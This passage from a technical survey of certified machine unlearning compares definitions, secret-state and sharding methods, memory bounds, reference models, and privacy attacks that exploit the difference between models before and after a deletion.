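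The right-hand side is what the system would release if it had trained without U and then received an empty request. The definition does not limit what T(S) itself may reveal.

To remove a known value from a mean, an operator needs only the old mean and the count. If 1,000 numbers average 0.5004 and the contributor of 0.9 withdraws, the new mean is 1000/999 × (0.5004 − 0.0009) = 0.5, exactly what retraining would give. If the operator then overwrites the old mean and count, the result also meets the strict requirement on the full internal state.

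For strongly convex losses in general, T(S) is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at the trained weights. The unlearner subtracts the deleted records' contribution, uses the remaining matrix to estimate the weights that retraining would produce, and adds noise. With 100 weights, the matrix has 5,050 distinct entries, regardless of the dataset's size.

Perhaps the best argument for allowing a secret state is that it can spare the operator from keeping the raw data. Neel and colleagues' perfect algorithm needs the retain set for its gradient steps, so the raw records of everyone who stayed remain on the server. Sekhari and colleagues' system stores a vector and a matrix instead, and they note that regulations may limit how long an operator can store raw user data. When there are many more records than weights, a thief may well learn less from their system than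 from one that has no secret state but keeps the data.

### Models trained on separate shards

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), a method that splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by majority vote. Within a shard, the system adds data to training one slice at a time and saves the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the operator returns to the last weights saved before the record's slice was added and retrains that shard's model from there.

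With 20 shards and requests covering 0.003% of the data, sharding made unlearning 3.13 times faster than full retraining on a purchase dataset and 1.658 times faster on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Unlearning would be about 20 times faster for a single request, but a batch of requests usually affects several shards.

The first version of the paper defines a record as unlearned if the operator releases a model that "could have" come from minimising the training loss without it. Neel and colleagues point out that this criterion is weaker than indistinguishability, because it requires only that retraining might produce the model. Suppose retraining produces model P 99% of the time and model Q the other 1%. An unlearner that always returned Q would meet the criterion, yet anyone who saw Q would have strong evidence of a deletion.

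A revised version of the paper requires the unlearned and retrained models to have identical distributions. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that SISA meets this stricter standard if people choose their deletions without regard to what the system has released. It also extends deletion guarantees to requests that do depend on earlier releases, using shards drawn independently of one another.

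SISA stores a lot of state, but that state need not hold traces of deleted records, because retraining replaces every saved model that used them, as long as the operator also erases the old checkpoints. Neel and colleagues' sharded algorithm instead continues training from the old weights, so its shard models have to stay secret.

### How much a system has to remember

*Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues, 2023) studies how little information an operator can keep in place of the training data and still unlearn examples. The learner chooses, from a fixed class, a predictor with the fewest training errors, and returns it with C bits of auxiliary information. The unlearner receives the deleted examples and those C bits, and must return exactly the predictor that the learner would have chosen for the remaining examples. Storing the whole dataset always works, so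 the question is when C can be much smaller.

The memory needed depends on the class of functions being learned. Ghazi and colleagues found a scheme that needs little memory for thresholds, which label every point on a line above some cutoff as positive. They also proved that the memory must grow in proportion to the number of possible points for point functions, which label a single point as positive.

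To get around such limits, they give each contributor a small ticket to present with any deletion request. The tickets come from a binary tree with the examples as its leaves. With eight examples, the ticket for example 5 holds one summary of examples 1 to 4, one of examples 7 and 8, and one of example 6. If contributor 5 withdraws, the unlearner merges these into a summary of the other seven examples. For thresholds, a group's summary can be its largest negative example, and merging means taking the maximum. With about a million examples and a million possible positions, a ticket holds 20 summaries of about 20 bits each, plus the example's number, or about 420 bits in all. The total size of the tickets still grows with the dataset, but no single party has to store much.

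Tickets do not remove the strict side's objection. Contributor 6's ticket holds a summary of example 5 alone, and if that example is negative, the summary is its exact position. The summary stays in the ticket after contributor 5 withdraws. Ghazi and colleagues suggest encrypting the tickets. They consider only one round of deletions, so their scheme never has to replace the tickets.

*The Space Complexity of Learning-Unlearning Algorithms* (Cherapanamjeri, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that only have to determine whether some member of the class fits all the remaining data, which is even less than producing a predictor. For thresholds, if data is only ever added, it is enough to store the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. If people can withdraw their data, any other example may become the largest negative or smallest positive, so central memory has to grow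 in proportion to the dataset. Ghazi and colleagues' threshold scheme avoids this growth because it only has to work on data that some threshold fits perfectly.

For a general class, central memory must be at least the smaller of the dataset's size and the class's eluder dimension, up to a constant. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of examples in which the earlier labels never determine the next one. A sufficient ticket size depends instead on the star number, which counts examples whose labels are undetermined even when all the others are known. Thresholds have a very large eluder dimension but a star number of only 2, so tickets help them greatly.

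Limiting the number of deletions also reduces the memory needed. If a set of threshold data contains a positive example at 5 and a negative one at 7, no threshold fits it, and a single deletion can fix this only by removing one of those two examples. A system that allows one deletion therefore needs to store at most two examples. For harder classes, the memory needed rises steeply with the number of deletions allowed.

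In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) consider an unlearner that receives only the trained model and the forget set, so the model must contain any other information the unlearner needs. Suppose a threshold learner always returns the leftmost positive point. It returns the model 3 for a dataset with positive points at 3 and 7, and also for one with positive points at 3 and 9. After 3 is deleted, the correct answers are 7 and 9 respectively, but the unlearner cannot determine which is right from the model and the deleted point alone.

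They measure the overhead as the amount of information about the dataset that the model must store. With 1,000 examples on a line of 1,024,000 positions, the ordinary model in their construction needs 10 bits, while one that supports exact deletion of up to 500 examples needs at least 5,000. This bound is much higher than Ghazi and colleagues' result for thresholds because the learner here must return one particular threshold, while Ghazi and colleagues could choose a learner that makes deletion easy.

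Their result for ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights, shows what the extra information might be. Suppose each input is one of several categories and each label is +1 or −1. The fitted weight for a category is the sum of its labels divided by the total of its example count and the penalty constant. A category with one example of each label and a category with two of each both get weight 0. With a penalty constant of 1, deleting a +1 changes the weight to −0.5 in the smaller category and to −0.25 in the larger one. The unlearner therefore needs the number of examples in each category, which Sekhari and colleagues' Hessian contains in this case.

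| Task | Information kept | Storage, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Convex losses with d weights (Sekhari and colleagues) | Central | d² numbers are enough |
| Point functions (Ghazi and colleagues) | Central | At least one bit per possible point |
| Classes whose C-bit summaries can be merged (Ghazi and colleagues) | Predictor and tickets | C log n bits per ticket are enough for n examples |
| Checking whether a threshold fits (Cherapanamjeri and colleagues) | Central | At least n bits |
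| Checking whether a linear separator in d dimensions fits, after up to k deletions (Cherapanamjeri and colleagues) | Central or tickets | At least d^(k−1) bits |
| Returning the leftmost of N positions with a positive label, after up to m deletions (Radić and colleagues) | Model only | At least m log(N/n) bits |

The lower bounds apply to what a system must hold before a deletion request arrives, so they do not rule out a full-state certificate, which covers what remains afterwards. A system can store the whole dataset and still satisfy the strict view if it erases the deleted record and every trace of it.

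### Replies from the strict side

An output-only definition does not require that erasure. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) allows the side information T(S) to be the entire dataset, so the unlearner can set its noise according to the retained data. But under this definition, an operator could also retrain without the deleted records for each release and still keep the original dataset, including those records, forever. The released models would match retraining with ε = δ = 0. To exclude this, supporters of secret state need a separate rule about what the operator must erase.

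A smaller secret state can also expose the person whose record was deleted. Sekhari and colleagues' learner stores the weights that exactly minimize the training loss, where the gradients of all the records sum to zero. Someone who obtains those weights and the other records can compute the deleted record's gradient exactly by summing the other gradients and reversing the sign. The operator could overwrite the old weights after a deletion, but the algorithm doesn't include this step, and Sekhari and colleagues leave successive deletions to future work.

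Lu and colleagues say the standard definition was designed for an attacker who can recover both the unlearned model and the remaining data. If the attacker got that data from the server, it is odd to assume that the secret weights stored beside it stayed safe. The assumption makes more sense if the attacker collected the data elsewhere, for instance from the other contributors.

The law may also cover more than released products. In January 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement with a California photo-storage company over allegations that it had deceived consumers about facial recognition. According to Sekhari and colleagues, the commission ordered the company to delete the data of users who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms derived from it. They take this to suggest that organisations must retrain after deletions. One settlement over deception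 does not establish a general duty, and they do not mention caches or checkpoints in describing it. Under the European right to erasure, much would depend on whether a cached matrix counts as personal data, which is harder to deny if someone can recover a record from it.

The choice between the two certificates depends on how far to trust the operator, which is partly a matter of judgement. It also depends on which models, if any, have an efficient algorithm that can meet the strict certificate, and on how much extra computation or noise this requires. If dropping the secret state takes only a few more gradient steps, an operator has little reason to keep it. If no efficient algorithm can meet the strict certificate for a model, the operator has to choose between an output-only certificate, full retraining and no guarantee.

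## What the unlearned model is compared with

Two certificates with the same ε and δ can guarantee different things, because researchers compare the unlearned model with different references. The standard reference is a model that the original learner trains on the retain set. Some authors also run the retrained model through the unlearner, and others accept the output of any procedure that has no access to the deleted records. In the formulas below, D is the dataset, F the forget set and R = D∖F the retain set. A is the learner, U is the unlearner, and ≈ means (ε, δ)-indistinguishable.

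### Retraining with the original learner

Guo and colleagues require

U(A(D), D, F) ≈ A(R),

where F is a single record in their basic definition. This is the most literal version of forgetting, since the result has to look like a model that never saw the record. It also ties the unlearned model's accuracy to that of the learner. For any loss between 0 and 1, the inequalities imply that the unlearned model's expected loss is at most e^ε times the retrained model's, plus δ. If retrained models misclassify 5% of new images on average, unlearned models misclassify at most about 5.5% at ε = 0.1 and 13.6% at ε = 1.

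The drawback is that the learner usually has to be noisy too, because noise can hide an approximate unlearner's error only if the reference is also noisy. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the training loss, so every model they train is slightly off its best fit, even if nobody asks for a deletion.

A learner can also satisfy the formula by ignoring its data. If it returns the same weights for every dataset, an unlearner that does nothing achieves ε = δ = 0. A less extreme case is a differentially private learner with so much noise that the data hardly affects the model. Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose significant accuracy even at large ε.

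### The same unlearner with an empty request

Sekhari and colleagues wanted to keep noise out of training, so they put the reference through the unlearner too:

U(A(D), T(D), F) ≈ U(A(R), T(R), ∅),

where T is the stored statistic that replaces the dataset. The unlearner adds noise on both sides, so the learner can return the exact minimum of its loss. The operator gives up accuracy only after a deletion.

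An observer may then be able to tell that a deletion has occurred. Suppose an operator publishes the exact mean of 1,000 numbers, each with two decimal places. The mean has at most five decimal places, while the noisy mean published after a deletion almost surely has more. The certificate hides which number the operator deleted, but not that a deletion occurred. The operator could hide that too by passing every new model through the unlearner with an empty request, but this would bring back the noise the definition was meant to avoid.

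This reference also allows an accurate learner to be paired with a useless unlearner. If the unlearner sets every weight to zero regardless of its input, both sides of the comparison are identical and ε = δ = 0. Guo and colleagues' definition rules out this pair because the learner would not produce zero weights from the retain set.

### Any algorithm that sees only the retain set

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, do not fix the reference at all. They require only that some certifying algorithm B exists such that, for every dataset and forget set,

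U(A(D), D, F) ≈ B(R).

The definition is meant to cover several earlier ones. Setting the reference algorithm B equal to the training algorithm A gives Guo and colleagues' version. In Sekhari and colleagues' version, B trains on the retain set and then runs the unlearner with an empty request. Koloskova and colleagues mostly use this second version. For one of their two methods, the proof compares the unlearned model with one trained on the retain set and then put through the same noisy fine-tuning. B is needed only for the proof and never has to be run.

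B must be a single algorithm, chosen before the dataset and forget set. If B could change with the request, its code could contain the deleted records, and it could add them back to R and train on everything. An unlearner that returned the original model unchanged would then satisfy the definition.

Even with a fixed B, an unlearner can satisfy the definition by discarding the trained model and fitting a poor one to ten of the retained records. B can be the same procedure, in which case ε = δ = 0.

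If the unlearner can read the whole dataset, the definition differs from Sekhari and colleagues' by only about a factor of two, although it looks much looser. The results of the real request and of an empty request must both be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from B(R), so they are (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ)-indistinguishable from each other. Heinzler and colleagues cite the same bound for any two forget sets that leave the same retain set. The definition therefore protects the identity of the deleted records from someone who knows the retained ones, but it does not guarantee that the result resembles anything the operator would have trained.

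*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) adopts this definition and specifies that "certified" refers to closeness to the reference, not to passing an empirical audit. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, are stricter about the baseline. They accept any measure of distance and any tolerance, but require the baseline to be retraining on the retain set. Under this requirement, an operator can count the noise step as part of its training procedure only if the models it releases before any deletion have also gone through that step.

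### Valid certificates for useless models

The zero-weight unlearner is an artificial example, but enough noise has much the same effect. Koloskova and colleagues describe a simple baseline that shrinks the weight vector to length C if it is longer, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation

(C/ε)·√(8 ln(1.25/δ))

to each weight. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this is about 9.7 times C. In a network with 20,000 weights, about the size of one that they tested, the noise vector is roughly 1,400 times as long as the model it covers. The certificate holds because any two vectors of length at most C are no more than 2C apart. It would hold equally well for two models trained on unrelated datasets.

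Experiments show the same problem in less extreme form. With conventional worst-case noise and a small penalty on large weights, Heinzler and colleagues' unlearned classifiers often performed close to random chance. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, the certified steps of Koloskova and colleagues' method cut accuracy to almost zero, and further training on the retain set restored it. That training did not weaken the certificate, because it used only the released weights and the retain set, and B can include the same training.

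A certificate therefore needs an accuracy requirement alongside it. Sekhari and colleagues use excess risk, the gap between a model's expected loss on new data and the lowest achievable expected loss. They define deletion capacity as the largest number of records an unlearner can delete while keeping the expected excess risk at or below 0.01, even when the deleted records are those whose removal raises the risk most.

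This requirement can fail even when unlearning is exact. Suppose a system estimates the probability of heads from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, 500 of which came up heads, and measures loss by squared error. The excess risk is then the squared distance between the estimate and 0.5. If only heads are deleted, the exact mean after m deletions is (500 − m)/(1000 − m). At the 167th deletion, the mean falls below 0.4 and the excess risk passes 0.01. Retraining would give the same estimate, so the loss of accuracy comes from the deletions. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no unlearner can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data and stay within this limit, even with access to every retained record.

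### Which requests and datasets the guarantee covers

Guo and colleagues' basic definition covers one deletion, but it extends to several if their ε values are added. After record x is deleted, the model is indistinguishable from A(D∖x) at ε. The definition also covers deleting a second record y from the model A(D∖x), so deleting both gives a model indistinguishable from A(D∖{x, y}) at 2ε. After k deletions the guarantee is kε, with a larger δ. For their own method, Guo and colleagues show that the error the noise must mask grows at most in proportion to the number of deletions, which leads to the same linear growth in ε.

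Sekhari and colleagues' definition covers a batch of up to m records at once. Their unlearner starts from a noise-free model and returns a noisy one, so the definition does not cover a second deletion that starts from the noisy model. Koloskova and colleagues state that their definition supports sequences of deletions, provided the requests do not depend on earlier releases.

In all three definitions the forget set may depend on the data; for example, everyone with an unusually high value might withdraw. Deletion requests that people choose after seeing a released model need a separate argument.

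*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) gives a narrower guarantee, for one particular dataset and forget set. The noise can then match the effect of the records actually deleted, which for an ordinary record may be far below the worst case. But the amount of noise can reveal information about the deleted records. If 999 retained numbers average 0.5 and the deleted number is 0.5, deleting it does not change the mean, so the release needs no noise, whereas deleting 0.9 would require some. An observer who knows this rule and sees a release without noise can infer that the deleted number was 0.5. Heinzler and colleagues avoid this by letting the noise depend on the retain set, which both sides of the comparison share, but not on the forget set.

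A guarantee for a single deletion request also has to specify the algorithm that the unlearner is compared with. If it only required that some certifying algorithm B exist, B could contain that request's deleted records, and every unlearner would satisfy the guarantee.

### Rényi divergence in place of (ε, δ)

Some authors limit the Rényi divergence between the two models instead. For distributions P and Q and an order α above 1, it is

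D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α],

where E_Q is the average over outcomes drawn from Q. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. The divergence generally changes if P and Q swap places, so a two-sided guarantee needs a bound in each direction. Koloskova and colleagues use it to follow the gap between two models through many noisy training steps, and convert to ε and δ at the end.

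The conversion adds log(1/δ)/(α − 1) to the Rényi bound, so the resulting ε depends strongly on the order α. With δ = 10⁻⁵, a Rényi bound of 0.1 converts to an ε of about 11.6 at order 2, 1.4 at order 10 and 0.2 at order 100. A Rényi certificate that omits α therefore cannot be compared with an (ε, δ) certificate.

### When many models fit the retained data

Papers on unlearning often describe the target as the model that minimises the loss on the retain set. This identifies a single model if the loss has a single minimiser. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) studies models with enough weights to fit the training data perfectly in many different ways. The original model fits every record, so it already minimises the loss on the retain set. If any minimiser counted as a valid result, an operator could comply by leaving the original model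 unchanged.

Suppose a linear model has three weights and two training records. The retained record has input (1, 0, 0) and label 2, and the deleted one has input (0, 1, 2) and label 5. Gradient descent from zero on both records ends at the weights (2, 1, 2). Without the deleted record, it ends at (2, 0, 0). Both models predict the retained label exactly, but the last two weights of the original model equal the last two entries of the deleted input.

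Block and colleagues also prove that a broad family of updates fails when the model fits every record perfectly. These methods start from the trained weights, take one step along the gradients of the loss on the retain set, the forget set or both, and add noise. The step may first multiply the gradients by a matrix, as a Newton update does. With a perfect fit, all the gradients are zero, so the method only adds noise to the original weights. The theorem does not cover later steps, when the noise has already made the fit imperfect. It also assumes that the loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. The usual logistic loss has no such minimum at finite weights, so its gradients become small but not zero.

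The proposed replacement target is the simplest model among those that minimise the loss on the retain set, for example the one with the shortest weight vector. In the example, this vector is (2, 0, 0), which retraining from zero weights also gives. For linear models, an unlearner can find it exactly by removing the part of the weight vector perpendicular to all the retained inputs.

The target is less clear when several models are equally simple. For two-layer networks, Block and colleagues measure simplicity by the number of active neurons. Their construction changes the second layer so that fewer neurons are active, erases the first-layer weights of the inactive neurons, and keeps the other first-layer weights as they were after training on the full dataset. The deleted records influenced those remaining weights, so the resulting network can still depend on the records, although Block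 and colleagues write that it "reveals no trace" of the larger dataset.

They also tested a practical version of the method on a small network trained on points from a sine curve and false points that all had the value 1.5. The task was to remove the influence of the false points. After 100 passes of ordinary training on the retained points, the network's largest deviation from the curve had a median of 1.85 over 20 trials. Their method reduced this to 1.07, which is still large for a curve that ranges from −1 to 1. The method provides no (ε, δ) certificate.

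None of this undermines the (ε, δ) definitions. Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with whatever the learner produces from the retain set, including the effect of its starting weights, so doing nothing fails in the three-weight example. *The Unseen Threat* describes both the (ε, δ) and the Rényi frameworks as assuming a unique minimizer or a unique stationary distribution (the distribution that noisy training settles into). The inequalities in the definitions don't need this assumption, but many of the proofs do, because they set the noise according to the distance between two minima.

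### What a complete certificate has to name

The table applies these distinctions to the main theorems of Guo and colleagues and of Sekhari and colleagues, each numbered Theorem 3 in its paper.

| A certificate should name | Guo and colleagues | Sekhari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The reference | The learner with a random term in its loss, run on the retain set | The unlearner, given a model trained on the retain set and an empty request |
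| What the comparison covers | Released weights | Released weights |
| The measure | ε alone or with δ, depending on the noise | ε of at most 1, with δ |
| The requests | One record, with separate results for batches and repeated deletions | One batch of up to m records |
| The datasets | All that satisfy a computable bound on the unlearner's error | All of size n |
| Conditions on training | Linear model, convex loss with a penalty on large weights, exact minimum | Strongly convex, Lipschitz loss whose curvature changes smoothly, exact or nearly exact minimum |
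| Accuracy | No bound | Bounds on expected excess risk before and after deletion |

Guo and colleagues' theorem sets no upper limit on the noise. The noise is proportional to the bound on the unlearner's error, so a loose bound still gives a valid certificate, but for a less accurate model. An operator has to check accuracy separately.

Sekhari and colleagues' theorem includes accuracy, but their algorithm needs a small correction to match their definition. As written, the algorithm sets the noise in proportion to m²/n², where m is the number of records in the request. The reference comes from an empty request, where m = 0, so it would receive no noise and the certificate would fail. The guarantee holds if the operator instead uses the largest permitted m and the original n for every request, including an empty one.

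## The view that matching a retrained model is the wrong goal

A person who withdraws their data may still be exposed even if a certificate covers the whole saved state and holds with ε = δ = 0. The certificate's inequalities compare the model released after a deletion with a retrained one. They don't limit what someone can learn by comparing that model with an earlier release, or from how other people reacted to the earlier release. A separate objection is that operators of language models often want to remove a fact or a skill, and no list of training records defines either.

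### Comparing the models before and after a deletion

In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how much an attacker can learn by comparing the models from before and after a deletion when the operator retrains from scratch each time, so that unlearning is exact. The attacker wants to know whether the operator trained on a particular record and then deleted it. The attacker submits the record to both models, which each return a probability for every class, and feeds the two lists of probabilities, or their difference, to a classifier. To train this classifier, the attacker builds imitation models on other data, retrains them after deleting known records, and observes how the probabilities change for deleted records and for records outside the training data.

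Chen and colleagues measured the attack's success by AUC, the probability that it scores a random deleted record higher than a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Dataset and model | AUC from the original model alone | AUC from both models |
|---|---|---|
| Insta-NY (categorical records), logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
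| Adult (income records), decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 images, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 images, ResNet50 | 0.548 | 0.719 |
| MNIST digits, small convolutional network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Adult, multilayer perceptron | 0.503 | 0.506 |

The original decision tree revealed nothing about who was in its training data, and the deletion itself made the record detectable. The last two networks in the table leaked almost nothing, even to an attacker with both versions of the model. Each model had 5,000 training records by default, so a single record probably mattered more than it would in a large dataset. The attack also weakened when the operator deleted several records at once. For logistic regression on Insta-NY, the AUC fell from 0.972 for one deletion to 0.842 for a batch of ten (0.2% of the data). Releasing predicted labels without probabilities brought the AUC close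 to 0.5.

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, recover the deleted record itself. Their attacker has the weights of both models and a public sample from the same population, but none of the training records. For linear regression, the calculation is short. Write each input x as a list of features that ends in a constant 1, which gives the model its intercept. Let β⁺ be the original weights, β⁻ the retrained weights, and C the matrix XᵀX + λI, where the rows of X are the original inputs and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Subtracting the equations for the two minima gives

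C(β⁺ − β⁻) = (y − xᵀβ⁻) · x,

where x and y are the deleted record's input and label. The term in brackets is a single number, the retrained model's error on the deleted record. The left-hand side is therefore a multiple of the deleted input, and the constant 1 at the end of x fixes the scale.

With no penalty, the best-fitting line for three records with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and labels 0, 1 and 5 has slope 2.5 and intercept −0.5. After the third person withdraws, retraining on the other two records gives slope 1 and intercept 0. The weights differ by (1.5, −0.5), and multiplying this difference by C, which has rows (5, 3) and (3, 3), gives (6, 3). Dividing by the last entry gives (2, 1), so the deleted input was 2. The last entry, 3, is the retrained model's error on the deleted record. The model predicts 2 there, so the label was 5.

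An attacker who does not know C can estimate it from the public sample, and any error in the estimate's overall scale cancels in the division. Bertran and colleagues reconstructed deleted inputs almost perfectly on 2018 American Community Survey income data for three US states. A leading membership attack on a single linear model did little better than chance on the same tasks.

The attack extends to models that train a linear layer on top of a fixed, publicly known network, a common setting for certified unlearning. The attacker first recovers the network's representation of the deleted input, then searches for an input that produces it. For losses other than squared error, a Newton approximation replaces the exact formula and the reconstructions get worse. On support vector machines with randomly generated features, the attack did about as well as picking the public record whose prediction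 changed most. Reconstructed images often resembled the deleted ones, but the models were simple, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled only 50.4% of new images.

People whose records stay in the training data may also be exposed. Chen and colleagues' attack had only a small effect on retained records, with an AUC below 0.6. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) considers an attack by the person who asked for the deletion, who is particularly well placed because they have usually had access to both models. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack that sorts records into forgotten, retained and unseen. Across five unlearning algorithms and six datasets, it found that unlearning can make retained records easier to identify.

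### Fresh noise, and the limits of what deletion promises

Neel and colleagues answer that the deletion step should be random. Suppose an operator publishes the mean of 1,000 numbers with noise, so that a true value of 0.5004 appears as 0.5034. After the contributor of 0.9 withdraws, the operator corrects the figure to 0.5030 without drawing new noise. Anyone can subtract the second figure from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves 0.0004. Multiplying by 1,000 shows that the deleted number was 0.4 above the mean of the rest, or about 0.9. Neel and colleagues identify this weakness in the method of Guo and colleagues, which randomises training but not deletion.

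If the operator instead draws new noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 for each release, the difference between two releases has noise with a standard deviation of about 0.007, which easily hides a change of 0.0004. In general, when two releases are each (ε, δ)-differentially private and their noise is independent, the pair is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. The noise in Neel and colleagues' theorem is too small for this, so the reply works only if the operator adds enough noise to hide a record's full effect, and even then the guarantee weakens with each further release.

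Chen and colleagues tried this defence on logistic regression. Differentially private training at ε = 4.64 cut the attack's AUC from about 0.97 to about 0.52. The theory allows almost perfect detection at that ε, so a better attack might succeed even though this one failed.

Others reply that deletion was never meant to keep earlier releases confidential. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2022) leaves comparison attacks out of its threat model because they rely on information published before the deletion request, which the paper says the right to be forgotten does not cover. *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy* (Godin and Lamontagne, 2022) argues that complying with deletion requests is separate from privacy, and defines compliance without any privacy requirement.

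This is a fair answer when the old model had already exposed the record. It is less convincing for Chen and colleagues' decision tree, where an attacker with only the old model had an AUC of 0.497. The leak appeared only when the operator released the second model in response to the deletion request, so someone who wanted to keep their participation secret would have been better off not making the request.

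### When people leave because of what a model revealed

Most certificates assume that people's decisions to withdraw don't depend on what the system has released. But security researchers might publish an attack that identifies members of some group in the training data, and many people in that group might then withdraw.

*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* shows how such requests break SISA, the sharding method that is exact when requests don't depend on earlier releases. Suppose a dataset contains every example twice, and the system randomly divides the data among three shards. Each shard's model is a lookup table that returns the right label for examples it has stored and abstains on all others. A majority vote is correct only if the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two-thirds of the examples. If everyone whose example the system labels correctly then withdraws their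 data, the two copies of every remaining example share a shard, so the system gets all of them wrong. Retraining with a new random division would get about two-thirds right again.

The predictions had revealed how the system divided the data into shards, and the deletion requests then depended on that division. In an experiment on three image datasets, the same researchers guessed each example's shard by finding which shard's model was most confident in the example's label. They then deleted the examples they had assigned to half of the shards. After retraining from scratch, the targeted shards' models should be less accurate than the others in half of all runs. Under SISA, the proportion differed from one half. Adding modest noise during training removed any detectable difference but reduced accuracy somewhat.

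Their remedy is to hide the random division rather than the data. The system draws its shards independently and publishes only predictions that are differentially private with respect to its own random choices. It also tracks how much it has revealed about those choices and retrains fully when it reaches a set limit. According to the paper, the constants in its theorem are too large to give useful guarantees in most realistic settings. Methods that add fresh noise after each request, such as Sekhari and colleagues' method, do not have this problem.

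Chourasia and Shah argue that even exact retraining is not enough. In their example, three people hold the numbers −2, 2 and a third number that is either −1 or 1. The operator publishes the sum, which equals the third number. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number withdraws. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does. The operator then recomputes the sum from the remaining numbers.

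| Third number | First sum | Who withdraws | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

An observer who knows how people react can work out the third number from the second sum, without seeing the first sum or the requests. The certificate still holds with ε = δ = 0, because the operator deleted the number and retrained exactly. The certificate compares the release with retraining on the people who remain, but the deleted number determined who remained. Chourasia and Shah prove that a similar construction lets an observer identify the record deleted at step i, from a single later release, with probability at least 1 − (1/2)^(i−3), which is more than 99% at step 10.

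They also show that a secret state can leak a record slowly, even when no deletion request depends on a release. Suppose an operator secretly keeps one bit of a deleted record and attaches a coin toss to every later model. The toss matches the bit with probability 0.54, whereas a retrained system would toss a fair coin. Each release on its own is within ε = 0.1 of retraining. After 1,000 releases, most of the tosses match the bit with probability about 99%. A full-state certificate would rule this out, because the stored bit is part of the state.

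Chourasia and Shah propose to forbid secret state and to compare the unlearned model with a random model that depends neither on the deleted record nor on requests that record influenced. They prove that a system can meet this standard under adaptive requests only if it also protects the privacy of the people who remain. If a method satisfies their definition with parameter ε₁ when requests ignore past releases, and is differentially private with parameter ε₂ for the remaining people, then it satisfies the definition with parameter ε₁ + p·ε₂ when requests depend on p earlier releases. Both ε₁ and ε₂ are Rényi divergences of the same order. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.5, the parameter for ten releases is 5.1.

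This takes away much of the appeal of certified unlearning, which was that it needs less noise than differential privacy. If the operator has to add noise for everybody, unlearning saves computation but doesn't improve accuracy. The examples rely on one record changing a release enough to alter what other people do. Chourasia and Shah prove that this can happen but don't measure how often it does, so it is unclear how much the problem matters in practice.

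### Defining deletion for the whole system

Garg and colleagues require that the collector's memory and everything others have seen look as if the user had never supplied the data. This is stricter than matching a retrained model. A system open to comparison attacks fails the requirement because others have seen the models released before and after the deletion.

The definition needs a restriction on the user's behaviour. Garg and colleagues describe a service that computes a secret pseudonym from each user's real name. A user registers, receives a pseudonym, opens a second account under that pseudonym and then deletes the first account. The second account still encodes the real name, and the service cannot detect this. They therefore assume that the user passes nothing on to others and asks for the deletion of everything the user supplied.

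The drawback is that the collector must keep everyone's data confidential from the start, including the data of people who never ask for deletion. A public bulletin board cannot comply, since other people have read the posts. Cohen and colleagues object to this and propose deletion-as-control, under which the collector's state after a deletion may not depend on the person's data "except insofar as that data has already affected other parties in the world".

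To make this precise, they take the messages that everyone except the deleted user actually sent and replay them to a fresh copy of the collector. A simulator chooses the random bits for the fresh copy. These bits must be (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from ordinary random bits, and with probability at least 1 − δ they must lead the copy to the same state as the real collector. If so, the state can plausibly be explained without involving the deleted user. If Bob copied Alice's post before she deleted it, his copy is among the replayed messages and may stay.

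Cohen and colleagues compare the definitions on four services. They call Godin and Lamontagne's definition "simulatable deletion". It lets a collector keep whatever other parties have already seen.

| Definition | Private file storage | Public bulletin board | Model trained once | Phone directory with usage counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Meaningful | Impossible to meet | Meaningful | Impossible to meet |
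| Match with retraining | Does not apply | Does not apply | Meaningful | Does not apply |
| Simulatable deletion | Meaningful | Too weak | Too weak | Too weak |
| Deletion-as-control | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful | Meaningful |

The entry for simulatable deletion on a bulletin board depends on the board's design. If the board keeps no record of who has read a post, the definition requires it to delete the post.

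The system in the three-number example fails Garg and colleagues' test, because the first published sum would have been 0 without the third person. It also fails Chourasia and Shah's test. It passes under deletion-as-control, because a collector that receives the same withdrawals from the other people ends up holding the same number. The definitions differ on whether deletion must undo a record's effect on other people's choices. An operator cannot undo that effect afterwards and can only limit it in advance by adding noise to every release.

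Deletion-as-control is also more lenient than retraining in that it lets an operator train a model with differential privacy, discard the data, and ignore every later deletion request. If all the contributors withdrew, a retrained model would have learned nothing, but deletion-as-control would let the operator keep using the original. Cohen and colleagues consider this an advantage because accuracy does not fall as people withdraw. Contributors who withdraw together to stop a company from profiting from their data would object that the company can still use the model.

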